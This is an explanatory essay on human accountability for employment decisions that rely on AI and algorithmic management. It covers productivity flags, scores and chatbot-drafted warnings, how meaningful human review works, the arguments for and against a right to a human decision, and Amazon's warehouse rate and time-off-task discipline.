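# Human accountability for employment decisions made with AI: flags, scores and performance documents

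## Flags, scores and performance documents in employment decisions

Employers have always disciplined people based on measurements of their work, and software now does much of the measuring. In many workplaces it also assigns tasks, compares workers with one another and alerts a manager when someone's results change. Researchers call this algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), applies the term to any software, with or without AI, that does all or part of a human manager's traditional job. California law calls an individual tool an automated decision system. According to *SB 947* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, such a system turns data into a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation,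 that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. A calculator or a database does not count. Human accountability becomes an issue when such an output contributes to a warning, a demotion or a dismissal.

An invented but ordinary case shows how this happens. A call centre's software records how many customer queries each employee closes. One employee closes 38 a day in March and 29 a day in April, and the software alerts her manager. The manager, who supervises fourteen other people, pastes the figures into an AI chatbot and asks for a written warning. The chatbot returns a page of fluent text about a sustained decline in productivity. The manager corrects a date, signs the page and sends it to the employee, with a copy to her personnel file. Nobody has acted in bad faith, and the employee may deserve the warning. But the company's routing software may have started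 sending her the longest complaints in April, in which case she closed fewer queries with the same effort.

### From data to consequence

Seven steps lie between the closed queries and the warning in the file. Workplaces divide them differently between software and people.

| Step | What happens | In the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A device or program captures data about the work | The software counts closed queries |
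| Pattern | A program compares the data with a target, with colleagues or with the worker's own past | April falls short of March |
| Flag or score | The comparison becomes a notice or a number | A notice appears on the manager's screen |
| Interpretation | Someone works out why the pattern arose | Less effort, harder complaints, illness or a fault in the count could each explain it |
| Choice of response | Someone picks among doing nothing, a conversation, training, a warning or dismissal | The manager goes for a warning |
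| Document | Someone, or a chatbot, puts the reasons in writing | The chatbot drafts and the manager signs |
| Consequence | The worker's position changes | The warning counts against her at the next review |

A score is a number or rank that a system gives a worker. A flag is a system's notice that a worker's record matches a pattern someone may need to look into. It is not a finding of fault, and a manager who treats it as one has skipped the step of interpreting it. Allocation is the assignment of tasks, shifts or jobs to workers by software. It happens before scoring and flagging, and can produce the pattern that another program later flags, as the routing of long complaints would here. A performance document is a written record of a worker's performance, such as a review, a warning or a performance improvement plan. A performance improvement plan lists a worker's shortcomings, sets targets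 and a deadline, and often precedes dismissal.

In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70,316 people across the 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Digital tools track the working hours of 37% of EU workers. Software sets the shifts of 24% and the tasks of 21%, and automatically ranks 12% against their colleagues. Only 7% said that a system could cancel their shifts automatically if their rating fell below a minimum. Software is therefore used less for imposing consequences than for recording work, and less in the later stages generally, though drafting documents is probably an exception. Writing is the most common purpose for which EU workers use AI in their jobs, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital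 monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), but that finding covers text of every kind, not warnings in particular.

Two American products illustrate the middle steps as a manager sees them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes Centrical, which turns live data on task completion, accuracy and sales into rankings and dashboards, and WorkTime, which monitors office computers and ranks people by productivity and distraction. Such tools often add coaching prompts or suggested interventions, and a suggested intervention already influences the manager's choice of response.

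The committee also describes a case in which no person interpreted the recorded events. A company put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans to evaluate how safely its drivers drove. When another car cut a driver off, the system counted the event against the driver, and drivers lost bonuses over things they could not control. The cameras may well have recorded each event correctly, but the error was in treating it as the driver's fault.

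Even a bare flag depends on earlier choices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out that even software that only offers recommendations has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them by the time a person sees the output. In the call centre, somebody chose to count closed queries instead of solved problems, and somebody decided how large a fall triggers a notice. Those people may work for the vendor that supplies the system and may never have heard of the employee. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

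### Who decides: three arrangements

The decision-maker is the person who chooses what happens to the worker and has the authority to choose otherwise. A reviewer checks a system's output before or after a decision and may also be the decision-maker. Someone in a head office who confirms that a warning cites the right figures but cannot withdraw it is only a reviewer.

Employers can combine people and systems in three ways. In the first, the system decides. For example, it cancels a worker's shifts when their rating drops below the minimum, without anyone reviewing the case first. In the second, the system recommends an action and a person approves it, as when a manager's screen shows a proposed written warning beside a button to confirm it. In the third, the system provides information and a person decides. A manager might see that an employee is closing fewer queries, ask the employee about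 it, listen to some calls and then choose a response, which may be to fix how queries are routed.

Human approval of a system's output can easily become an arrangement in which the system decides, though the two look alike on an organisation chart. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Another is the working conditions of the person who approves. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation", from a 2019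 paper by Wagner, for arrangements in which a human makes the decision under the influence of a system's recommendation.

Under British law, a decision is solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement, according to *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Meaningful human involvement means review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Most employers the ICO questioned about recruitment said their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO found that many tools were used to make decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). This finding may not fully apply to warnings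 and dismissals, because recruiters assess far more people than a manager with fifteen staff does. It is still a reason to distrust the label "decision support" until someone has checked how the work is done.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests that the task description of the person who supervises the system should state the power to override it. That person should have a maximum workload per shift, and the institution should record and analyse every override. For high-impact decisions such as disciplinary proceedings, more than one person should check the case independently. If a reviewer hardly ever overrides the system, the reviewer may be inattentive or the system may hardly ever be wrong. The checklist also suggests that the institution plant simulated errors among the real cases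 and measure how quickly and accurately the reviewer catches them, which helps to show which explanation is right.

The call-centre manager could belong to any of these groups except the fully automatic one. If she listened to the April calls, concluded that a warning was right and only then turned to the chatbot, she made the decision herself and the system only informed her. If she asked the chatbot what to do about a fall of nine queries a day and took its answer, she approved a recommendation. The signed page in the personnel file would be the same in both cases, so a signature is poor evidence that the person who signed made the decision.

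### Accountability, liability and presence

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong and bear consequences for it. Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong, and it can fall on an employer, a vendor or sometimes a manager. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the AI principles first issued in 2019, makes a similar distinction. It describes accountability as an expectation, based on ethics or a code of conduct, that people and organisations can explain their actions and will act to secure a better outcome after a bad one. It uses "liability" to refer to adverse legal consequences.

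A company can be liable for a decision without anyone being held accountable for it. Suppose the warning was wrong and the employee loses her job because of it. A court might order the company to pay compensation, while nobody inside the company has to explain why the manager chose a warning or change the routing software that caused the problem. A manager can also be held accountable without any court being involved, for example if she apologises, withdraws the warning and accepts a reprimand from her superior.

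A manager who signs a warning but cannot say what the figures measured, or has no power to drop the matter, only makes it look as if a person made the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns organisations against adding a person to deflect accountability for what a system does. This may be worse for the worker than open automation, because she will direct her objection to someone who cannot act on it.

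### How common the systems are

The OECD survey provided the first representative cross-country figures from employers. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States whether their firms had any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90% of managers reported at least one, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The gap is much wider for tools that evaluate workers, at 90% in the United States, 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, tools that reward good performance (23%) are more common than tools that sanction poor performance (14%).

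Some 60% of managers said the tools had improved the quality of their own decisions, though this measures their perception and not whether the decisions were right. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who use such tools also reported at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28%), followed by difficulty understanding the system's logic and poor protection of workers' health (27% each), but the margin is too thin to make much of the ranking. Nearly 90% of managers said their firms already had guidelines, audits, worker consultation or some other safeguard, so a good part of the concern about accountability must come from firms that have safeguards on paper.

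The headline percentages are somewhat inflated. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues point out that such a wide definition groups firms that only log working time with firms that combine intrusive surveillance and automatic evaluation. Managers also answer for the whole firm, where one tool in one department is enough for a yes, while workers answer for their own jobs. The newest official survey report, *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, uses workers' answers from 2024 and gives much lower figures. According to the report, a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates the tasks of 18% and determines the working hours of 10%. That last figure is less than half the Joint Research Centre's 24% for shifts. The wording probably explains some of the difference, since the Centre asked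 about shifts that reach workers automatically through a digital device, and some respondents may have counted an app that delivers a roster their manager wrote.

All these percentages count tools and functions, so they do not show who chose the response to a flag. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes supporters of a Californian bill who cite a 2025 survey on that question by the company ResumeBuilder. In the survey, 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and terminations, and a fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. A company survey cited in a campaign letter deserves much less weight than the official surveys. For the most part, how often a person really decides still has to be established case by case.

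### The principle

A person with the authority to choose otherwise should decide what, if anything, to do about a flag, a score or a drafted performance document. That person should answer for the decision by explaining it, correcting it if it is wrong and bearing consequences for it.

In *Should managers use AI to judge employees?*, Tussyadiah (2026) presents a version of this principle from management research: AI can reveal patterns that managers overlook, but managers must interpret the evidence, make the final decision and be willing to stand behind it. Others doubt that this protects workers, since managers have their own biases and human reviewers often miss a system's errors. The principle also leaves open how responsible an employer is when it gave the manager the tool, the targets and ten minutes per case. Court cases and deployed systems test the principle on whether the person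 really decides and who is accountable if the decision is wrong.

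## The case for and against leaving the decision to a person

The most familiar argument for a human decision is that software makes mistakes and a person can catch them. Its strength depends on how many flags are wrong and how many of those errors the person notices. A worked example with invented figures shows how the two interact.

Suppose the call-centre company employs 2,000 people and 40 of them have a real problem, meaning a lasting shortfall in their own work that the company has good reason to address. The software flags 90% of those 40, or 36 people. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,960, or 98 people. Only 36 of the 134 flags, or 27%, are right, because the 5% error rate applies to a group 49 times larger than the group the company is looking for.

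A careful reviewer who clears 80% of the wrong flags and keeps 95% of the correct ones raises the share of remaining flags that are correct to about 64%. A hurried reviewer who clears 10% of the wrong flags and none of the correct ones leaves it at about 29%. With the hurried reviewer, the company can say that a person looked at every case, but almost nothing has changed for the workers. Experiments can test how closely real reviewers resemble either one.

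Now suppose the vendor improves the software, so that it wrongly flags 0.5% of workers instead of 5%.

| Arrangement | Correct flags left | Wrong flags left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, no review | 36 | 98 | 27% |
| Original software, hurried review | 36 | 88 | 29% |
| Original software, careful review | 34 | 20 | 64% |
| Better software, no review | 36 | 10 | 79% |
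| Better software, careful review | 34 | 2 | 95% |

(Numbers of people are rounded; the percentages come from the unrounded figures.)

The better software without review outperforms the original software with a careful reviewer. With the better software, review also takes longer for each wrongly flagged person it clears. At 30 minutes a flag, the careful reviewer spends 67 hours on the original 134 flags and clears 78 wrongly flagged people, about 51 minutes each. With the better software, she spends 23 hours and clears eight, nearly three hours each. If the false-flag rate fell to 0.1%, she would wrongly clear slightly more people than she rightly cleared. Review might still be worthwhile, since a wrongful dismissal does far more harm than a missed chance to coach someone, but the argument from error weakens as systems improve.

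It is reasonable to expect these tools to improve. Charlwood (2022), in *Can HR adapt to the paradoxes of artificial intelligence*, calls the problems of bias and unfairness in AI "eminently solvable" and sees more danger in how the AI industry is organised and how employers use technology to arrange work. But no real company knows its own version of the 5%. Someone has to investigate a sample of flagged and unflagged workers to find it, and a vendor's figure may not hold elsewhere. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis. In outside tests, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

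But checking a sample gives a person a much smaller role than deciding every case. Anyone who wants a person to decide every case needs reasons that would still hold if the software were very accurate.

### Facts missing from the data

The count of closed queries does not show why it has fallen. The cause may be harder complaints, a faulty counter, leave taken during the month, or a disability that slows an employee's typing.

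Berg and Johnston (2025), in *AI in human resource management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, argue that a system can learn only from work that leaves a digital trace. In one project they describe, meat-processing workers wore sensors that recorded their movements, and software classified each activity as productive or unproductive. Nobody had programmed the software to allow for unexpected problems on the line. Software that monitors office work has a similar weakness, because an employee who is away from her computer may still be working. Berg and Johnston also point to work-to-rule protests, in which employees do only what their job descriptions require. These protests are among the most disruptive, which suggests that job descriptions leave out much of the necessary work.

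The company should improve its data by connecting the leave records, weighting queries by difficulty and testing the counter. These fixes would help every worker with the same problem, whereas a reviewer who spots the problem in one case helps one worker. But the company can only add the facts it has thought of. An employee may also have good reason to keep her medical history out of a scoring system, but be willing to mention it to a manager when it matters. Some relevant facts will therefore reach the company only if someone asks her.

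### Detecting a pattern and choosing a response

Suppose the software improves until it correctly flags the 36 people and nobody else. Fifteen of them never received training on a new product, nine are exhausted after months of overtime, and the other twelve have been avoiding difficult calls. If the system sends all 36 a written warning, it has identified the right people but chosen a poor response for 24 of them. One of the twelve retires next month, so the sensible response in her case may be to do nothing.

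Liu, Raji and colleagues, who study automated decisions in courts, hospitals and public services, describe a real example of the same gap in American courts, which use software to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Judges use the prediction when deciding whether to jail someone before trial. Courts also use it to recommend supervised release, which can mean electronic monitoring in one place and help from counsellors in another. Judges cannot tell from the prediction alone which of these a defendant should get.

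The difference can be put in the notation of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions. Let X stand for what the company knows about a worker, and let Y be 1 if the worker meets next quarter's target and 0 if not. Y(0) is the result without coaching and Y(1) is the result with it. Then:

- E[Y(0) | X] is the chance that a worker with this record meets the target if nobody steps in. A low value means a high risk.
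- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] is the amount by which coaching would change that chance.

Suppose one flagged employee has a 20% chance of meeting the target without coaching and a 25% chance with it, while another has a 40% chance without coaching and an 80% chance with it. A ranking by risk puts the first employee ahead of the second for coaching, although coaching would raise the first employee's chance by only 5 percentage points and the second's by 40.

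Estimating the effect of a response is harder than estimating risk. The company needs records of similar workers who did and did not receive coaching. If it has always answered this pattern with a warning, it cannot tell from its data what coaching would have achieved. If managers coached only the people they privately thought promising, the data will make coaching look better than it is. Even a good prediction may achieve little by itself. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a randomised trial, while a study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested weak effects or none. The two settings differ too much for a clean comparison, but Georgia State's programme gave students advice as well as producing warnings about them.

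With enough data, a system could estimate the effect of each possible response and recommend the best one for a stated goal, but someone still has to state the goal. The company might want the largest rise in output per hour of coaching, or to help those who are struggling most, and the two employees above show that these goals can conflict. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, that "fairness and optimization don't often go together very nicely". The conflict is sharper in dismissals, because the choice that maximises output may be one the company cannot defend to the person who loses her job. Tussyadiah argues that an algorithm "cannot determine what is fair or just", and that dismissal and promotion require a manager to consider exceptional circumstances and exercise moral responsibility.

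### Reasons, a hearing and someone who can change the outcome

Cappelli gives the example of scheduling software that assigns an employee two Saturdays in a row. She cannot usefully complain to her supervisor, who did not write the roster, and the supervisor cannot agree that it was unfair and promise to make up for it next week. Cappelli thinks that taking such decisions away from people weakens the relationship between supervisors and their staff, which he considers the heart of an organisation.

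The complaint about Saturdays combines three separate claims. The employee wants to know why it happened, to explain her side (perhaps that she cares for a parent at weekends), and to reach someone with the power to change the roster.

Reasons matter partly because without them a worker cannot spot a mistake or learn what to do differently. Berg and Johnston describe a freelancing platform that replaced its scoring formula without notice and kept the new one secret so that freelancers could not game it. The freelancers then had no way to find out what they were doing well or badly. Cappelli argues that a hiring manager with five test results could once say that a candidate did well on three of them, but that a single score built from everything in the file can leave the manager unable to say what produced it, even though it may predict better.

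A hearing lets the worker give the company information, which an explanation does not. It is more useful still if the manager can reverse the decision. If the call-centre employee asks why she received a warning when others got training, a manager with that power has to answer her or withdraw the warning. But the manager may also be blamed for errors she could not have seen.

### The case against the human decision

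Cappelli also supplies much of the evidence for the other side. He told Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, that bosses are prone to bias and faulty memory, and that they put too much weight on recent events when reviewing a longer period. He thinks AI can often give a more objective assessment. In the Wharton interview, he called much current practice in human resources "lousy", so improving on it might not be hard.

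Research on performance ratings supports him. When two supervisors rate the same person, their ratings correlate at only about 0.52 by the standard estimate. If ratings follow a bell curve, a worker whom one supervisor places in the lower half has about a one-in-three chance of being in the upper half with another. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues analysed two samples covering 734 rated employees. More than 49% of the variation in ratings was related to who did the rating. General differences between the employees accounted for just over 27% at the low end. Specific skills such as teamwork, which the rating forms were designed to measure, accounted for 1% to 11%.

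A system, by contrast, applies one standard to all 2,000 workers, without favouritism, and retains the record of what happened in January. It can also process far more evidence than a manager can. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate card company Ramp, said in the Carrier Management article that he would feel bad if his manager had a few hours for his review and spent them reading 2% of his work.

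Review also takes time that the company could spend coaching people. If the software produces 134 new flags every week, checking them at half an hour each takes 67 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs.

The most serious objection is that the person may add prejudice instead of the context they are meant to provide. The careful reviewer described earlier clears 80% of the wrong flags. If half of the 98 wrongly flagged workers resemble her, she could reach that rate by clearing 90% of those workers and 70% of the others. About five workers who resemble her would then keep a wrong flag, compared with about fifteen who do not. Her review would make the flags much more accurate but also introduce discrimination that was not there before. Evidence from recruitment suggests that this worry is realistic. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found across 15 firms that managers who appeared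 to hire against the recommendations of a job test ended up with worse hires on average.

Many workers seem to share these doubts about managers. WorkLife's *Can AI make performance reviews less biased?* (2025) reports a survey of over 3,000 American employees by the research firm Gartner, in which more than 80% thought algorithms could give fairer and more accurate reviews than their managers. According to the University of New Hampshire (2025), its accounting researcher Yunshil Cha found that employees who expected a supervisor to be biased considered computer evaluation more trustworthy. These findings are about what people expect from algorithms rather than their experience of being evaluated by one. Still, it is hard to insist on a human decision for the sake of workers' dignity if a large majority of them would prefer something else.

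*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) develops the most thorough legal version of this position. Huq tests four grounds for such a right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the reasoning behind the decision, and side effects on society. He concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He writes about decisions by the state, so his argument applies only partly to private employers. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) examines the right in European data protection law and finds that it "has failed on all counts", from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity.

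### How far the objections reach

The evidence against managers is strong for one task, scoring someone's performance. It has much less bearing on whether a manager can find out that an employee was on leave or that her headset was broken. Some of the disagreement between supervisors may also reflect real differences in what they see. Jackson and colleagues discuss the possibility that one supervisor sees an employee with clients while another sees her managing deliveries, so both ratings are accurate about different parts of the job. They consider it reasonable that this explains some of the variation, though not all of it. The hiring study has a similar limit because recruiters judge strangers. A manager usually knows her staff, which gives her more relevant facts but also more opportunity for grudges.

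Consistency is also worth less than it first appears, because applying one standard to everyone is fair only if the standard suits all of their jobs. If the routing software sends one team all the long complaints, a consistent system will mark down everyone in that team every month until somebody notices, whereas managers' errors are more scattered. UNLEASH (2026), a trade publication for human resources staff, adds that a system needs a fixed definition of good performance, and that this definition favours some behaviours over others before anyone applies it.

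In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the argument that machines would decide better because humans are flawed. They argue that this comparison leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Huq, who makes the leading argument against a general right to a human decision, partly agrees. Huq would exclude machines from ethically or morally charged judgements, and would abandon machine evaluation of employees where there is no good measure of their job performance. These exceptions cover many dismissals, so even Huq's argument leaves room for a right to a human decision in the cases that matter most to workers.

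### A decision or an appeal

Huq suggests that the dispute is about when people should be involved, since people already design and test every system. In practice, an employer can either have a person decide before anything happens to the worker or let the system act and have a person available if the worker objects. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, defend an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that the state must give people a fair procedure before it takes something from them. Adam-Prassl would place people before, after and above the automated process, with roles that include designing and supervising it.

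When AI assigns a task, letting the worker appeal to a supervisor is usually enough. One bad assignment does little harm, and the supervisor can correct it the next day. The worker can supply missing facts, for instance that she cannot lift heavy boxes this week. Managers can choose among goals in advance rather than for each shift, for example by ruling that nobody works more than two Saturdays a month. But the supervisor needs real power to change the assignment, which Cappelli's supervisor lacks.

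Letting workers choose from a system's recommendations may be better than either option. Managers at the British telecommunications company BT used to assign jobs to its field technicians. BT replaced this with a system, built with the technicians' involvement, that recommends a list of jobs for each technician to choose from. Berg and Johnston report that productivity rose by 10% and that absence for mental health reasons fell by more than a third. The technicians, who have facts the system lacks, make the choice, and no manager reviews it. This is one company's experience, and consulting the technicians may have contributed as much to the gains as the software did.

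Dismissal is different because appeals come too late and too few people make them. Suppose the company dismissed all 134 flagged workers and let them appeal to the careful reviewer. If half of the 98 wrongly flagged workers appealed, she would reinstate about 39, and 59 would stay dismissed. If she had examined every case first, about 20 of the 98 would have been dismissed. Those who appeal may also be the more confident workers, or those who can manage without pay while they wait, rather than those with the strongest cases.

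The four reasons therefore have different force when a job is at stake:

- Missing facts justify a hearing before the decision, because the worker may be the only source of them.
- The choice among responses justifies a human decision most directly. Whether to retrain, warn or dismiss someone depends on what the company owes her as well as on what will raise output, and no record of past cases settles that.
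- The claim to reasons justifies less than its supporters often suppose. Software can produce reasons and managers can invent them, so what the worker needs is an explanation she can check, from whatever source.
- The need for someone who can be questioned and can reverse the outcome would allow an appeal on its own. Combined with the choice of response, it favours giving the decision and the duty to defend it to the same person.

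The objections then mainly concern how that person works. If the company records which flags each manager clears, it can check whether she treats one group more leniently than another. The 67 hours of review are also a light burden, at least where line managers decide, because they share the work. With teams of fifteen, the company has about 133 managers, so each would review about one of the 134 flags and spend roughly half an hour on it. A real investigation before a dismissal will take much longer, but few flags should get that far.

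Warnings and improvement plans lie between task assignments and dismissals. An uncontested warning stays in the file and may later support a dismissal, which is a good reason to treat it like one, even though an employer can withdraw it on appeal. The same goes for a long run of task assignments. If an employee was assigned the longest complaints in April and had no practical way to object at the time, the manager who considers dismissing her in September needs the authority to examine how the complaints were assigned as well as her score.

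## Amazon: warnings and dismissals generated from productivity data

The manager in the call-centre example sees a flag and then asks a chatbot for a warning. A lawyer for Amazon said that software in the company's American warehouses produced the warning along with the flag, and that a supervisor who disagreed had to stop it. Amazon disowned this account after it became public. Documents from labour cases, leaked guidelines and a French investigation describe the process in detail, mostly as it worked between 2017 and 2020.

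### How scans became a rate

Warehouse workers scan the items they store, count, pick or pack. Software turns the scans into an hourly rate for each worker and compares it with a target. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) follows Gerald Bryson, who counted stock on Staten Island. In December 2018, he received a notice for counting 295 items an hour when Amazon expected 478.

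PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes how Amazon used a system called ADAPT to set productivity targets in Canada. The target was the level that 75% of workers reached or exceeded. The bottom 5% became eligible for corrective action, starting with written warnings. The third warning was final, after which the process could "progress to termination". Amazon told Reuters that its goals are "fair and based on what the majority of the team is actually accomplishing".

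A warehouse with 2,000 workers always has 100 people in its bottom 5%, even if everyone speeds up by a tenth. Amazon can also change the target. According to Human Resources Online, Amazon said in 2019 that it changed rates only when more than 75% of a site's workers were meeting their goals. If 85% of the 2,000 meet the target and Amazon resets it to the level that 75% reach, about 200 people who met the old target will miss the new one while working at the same speed. Their records will look like those of people who slowed down.

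Workers dispute that most of them meet the targets. One told PressProgress that often only one or two people did. If 75% of the same workers reach the official target, this worker's account can be true only if supervisors were quoting a higher one. The worker's trainer had given the rate as 400 items an hour, and the worker later heard that it was 450.

Bryson's file also shows how accurate notices can mislead. His first warning was for 22 counting errors over three days, including recording 19 products in a bin that held 20. Six such notices within a year would have cost him his job. He slowed down to count correctly and received a notice for being slow. He sped up to 371 items an hour, still below target, and received more notices, some of them for errors. In January 2019, he received praise for counting nearly 8,000 items in four days. Each notice may have been correct, but read in order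 they show a man giving up speed for accuracy, then accuracy for speed, which calls for a different response from carelessness or idleness.

### How gaps between scans became time off task

The scanner also records when a worker is not scanning. Amazon calls these gaps time off task. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) sets out the 2019 guidelines for the Staten Island warehouse, which worked like this:

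1. Software added up the minutes in which each worker's scanner was inactive.
2. On every shift, each manager used the tool to identify the "top offender", the worker with the most inactive time.
3. The manager asked that worker to explain each gap and deducted any time with a good reason. Stand-up meetings and paid breaks also came off the total.
4. If the worker could justify the time, the manager moved on to the worker with the second-highest total.
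5. Otherwise the manager gave feedback and, where the remaining minutes crossed a threshold, a written warning or worse.

The penalty depended on the remaining minutes and on any warnings from the previous 12 months:

| Time off task in one day | No earlier warning | After a first written warning | After a final written warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
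| 60 to 119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

In a sample case from March 2019, a worker had to explain five gaps. The manager excused 10 minutes in the bathroom and 5 minutes of equipment trouble, but counted 15 minutes spent going to the wrong floor, 10 spent talking to a colleague and 11 that the worker could not remember. The counted gaps totaled 36 minutes, six more than the threshold for a written warning. The note on the longest gap records only that the worker went to floor one and "was sent to floor 2". If someone had given the worker the wrong floor, the manager could have deducted those 15 minutes and there would have been no grounds for a warning.

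So a person at this warehouse did interpret the data, and their judgement could change the result. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s "Time Off Task" System Made False Assumptions about Workers' Time Management* faults the system for failing to account for breaks or equipment problems. The raw count did ignore these, but under the guidelines, managers were supposed to correct it. The greater difficulty for workers was having to explain the time themselves. The eleven forgotten minutes counted as misconduct because nobody could explain them, although forgetting where one was is hardly evidence of idleness.

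The burden was heavier when a job was at stake. Another worker's scanner was inactive for three hours and 57 minutes in one day in 2019. The manager gave the worker a list of every gap, and the worker justified an hour and 12 minutes, including a 12-minute workstation fault. Amazon dismissed the worker for the other two hours and 45 minutes. The worker may well have been idle for most of that time, but to keep the job, they would have had to account for at least another 46 minutes from memory.

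The guidelines stated that the aim was an environment "not where we are writing everyone up" but where workers know that managers check. Searching for a top offender is hard to reconcile with that aim, because every shift has one, even when everyone worked hard.

### The Baltimore letter

On 4 September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that hears complaints of unfair treatment of workers who organise, about a man who had contested his dismissal. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the lawyer wrote that Amazon's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". Lecher (2019) made the letter public in The Verge article *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*. Between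 August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers, roughly 10% of the workforce, at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency.

Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system". It told KUOW (*Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*) that the lawyer had misstated the system's power to decide and that it was correcting the record with the board. The company also said supervisors could override the process, according to Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity*. Human Resources Online reports that Amazon described training plans for the bottom 5% and an appeal system for dismissals. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 employees "turned over in Baltimore related to productivity".

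The two accounts are compatible on warnings, since a system can generate a warning without a supervisor's input and still let a supervisor block it. KUOW reports that, according to the same letter, managers checked workers' explanations every day and could stop a warning for time off task if the explanation satisfied them. The accounts conflict on dismissals. According to the lawyer, the system dismissed a worker automatically after several warnings, but Amazon denies that any dismissal happened that way. The available documents do not show whether someone in Baltimore had to approve each of the 300 dismissals or only had the chance to object.

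Each version also suited its audience. Evidence that no supervisor chose to fire a worker helps an employer accused of firing him for organising. Amazon's law firm filed the Staten Island guidelines in 2020 for a similar purpose, to defeat a charge that the company had retaliated against a worker who collected signatures for a petition. With the public, the company looks better if a person was in charge. An employer that can describe its process either way has not made clear who is accountable for a dismissal.

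It is also uncertain how common such dismissals were. Amazon has said that under 1% of its terminations in 2019 were for time off task or missed rates, according to Vice. That cannot have been true of Baltimore a year earlier, because 300 dismissals would be under 1% of terminations only if the site had lost more than 30,000 people from a workforce of about 3,000. Either Baltimore was unusual, or the practice declined sharply, or Amazon counted differently. The company told Business Insider that terminations were falling in Baltimore and across North America. But Vice obtained a list of 18 Staten Island workers whom Amazon dismissed under the two-hour rule in eight weeks of early 2020.

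### When discipline is the default

When no manager examines a case, the system's default determines the outcome. If a flag itself produces the disciplinary document, a busy manager who does nothing has in effect issued a warning, whereas doing nothing in the call centre means the matter is dropped.

Suppose software flags 100 workers and 30 of the flags are wrong. The manager has time to examine half of the flags, including 15 of the wrong ones. She clears 12 of those 15 and upholds all the correct flags she examines.

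| What happens if the manager does nothing | Wrong warnings | Justified warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The warning goes out | 18 | 70 |
| The flag lapses | 3 | 35 |

The manager is equally careful in both rows. The first row has 15 more wrong warnings because she never reached those flags. If she had time to review all 100, both arrangements would produce six wrong warnings and 70 justified ones. An employer can fairly object that letting unreviewed flags lapse also loses 35 justified warnings. That loss might be too great if a flag led only to a first conversation about coaching. But when a warning counts towards dismissal, wrongly punishing a worker seems worse than failing to punish one who deserves it, and the employer can recover the missed cases by giving the manager more time.

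The default also means that a supervisor who stops a warning may have to justify the exception to her own manager, while one who lets it through needs no reason. If the warning later proves wrong, she can truthfully say that she did not issue it. Reversing the default would require her to write down why the worker deserves a warning before one is created, and she could then be asked to defend those reasons.

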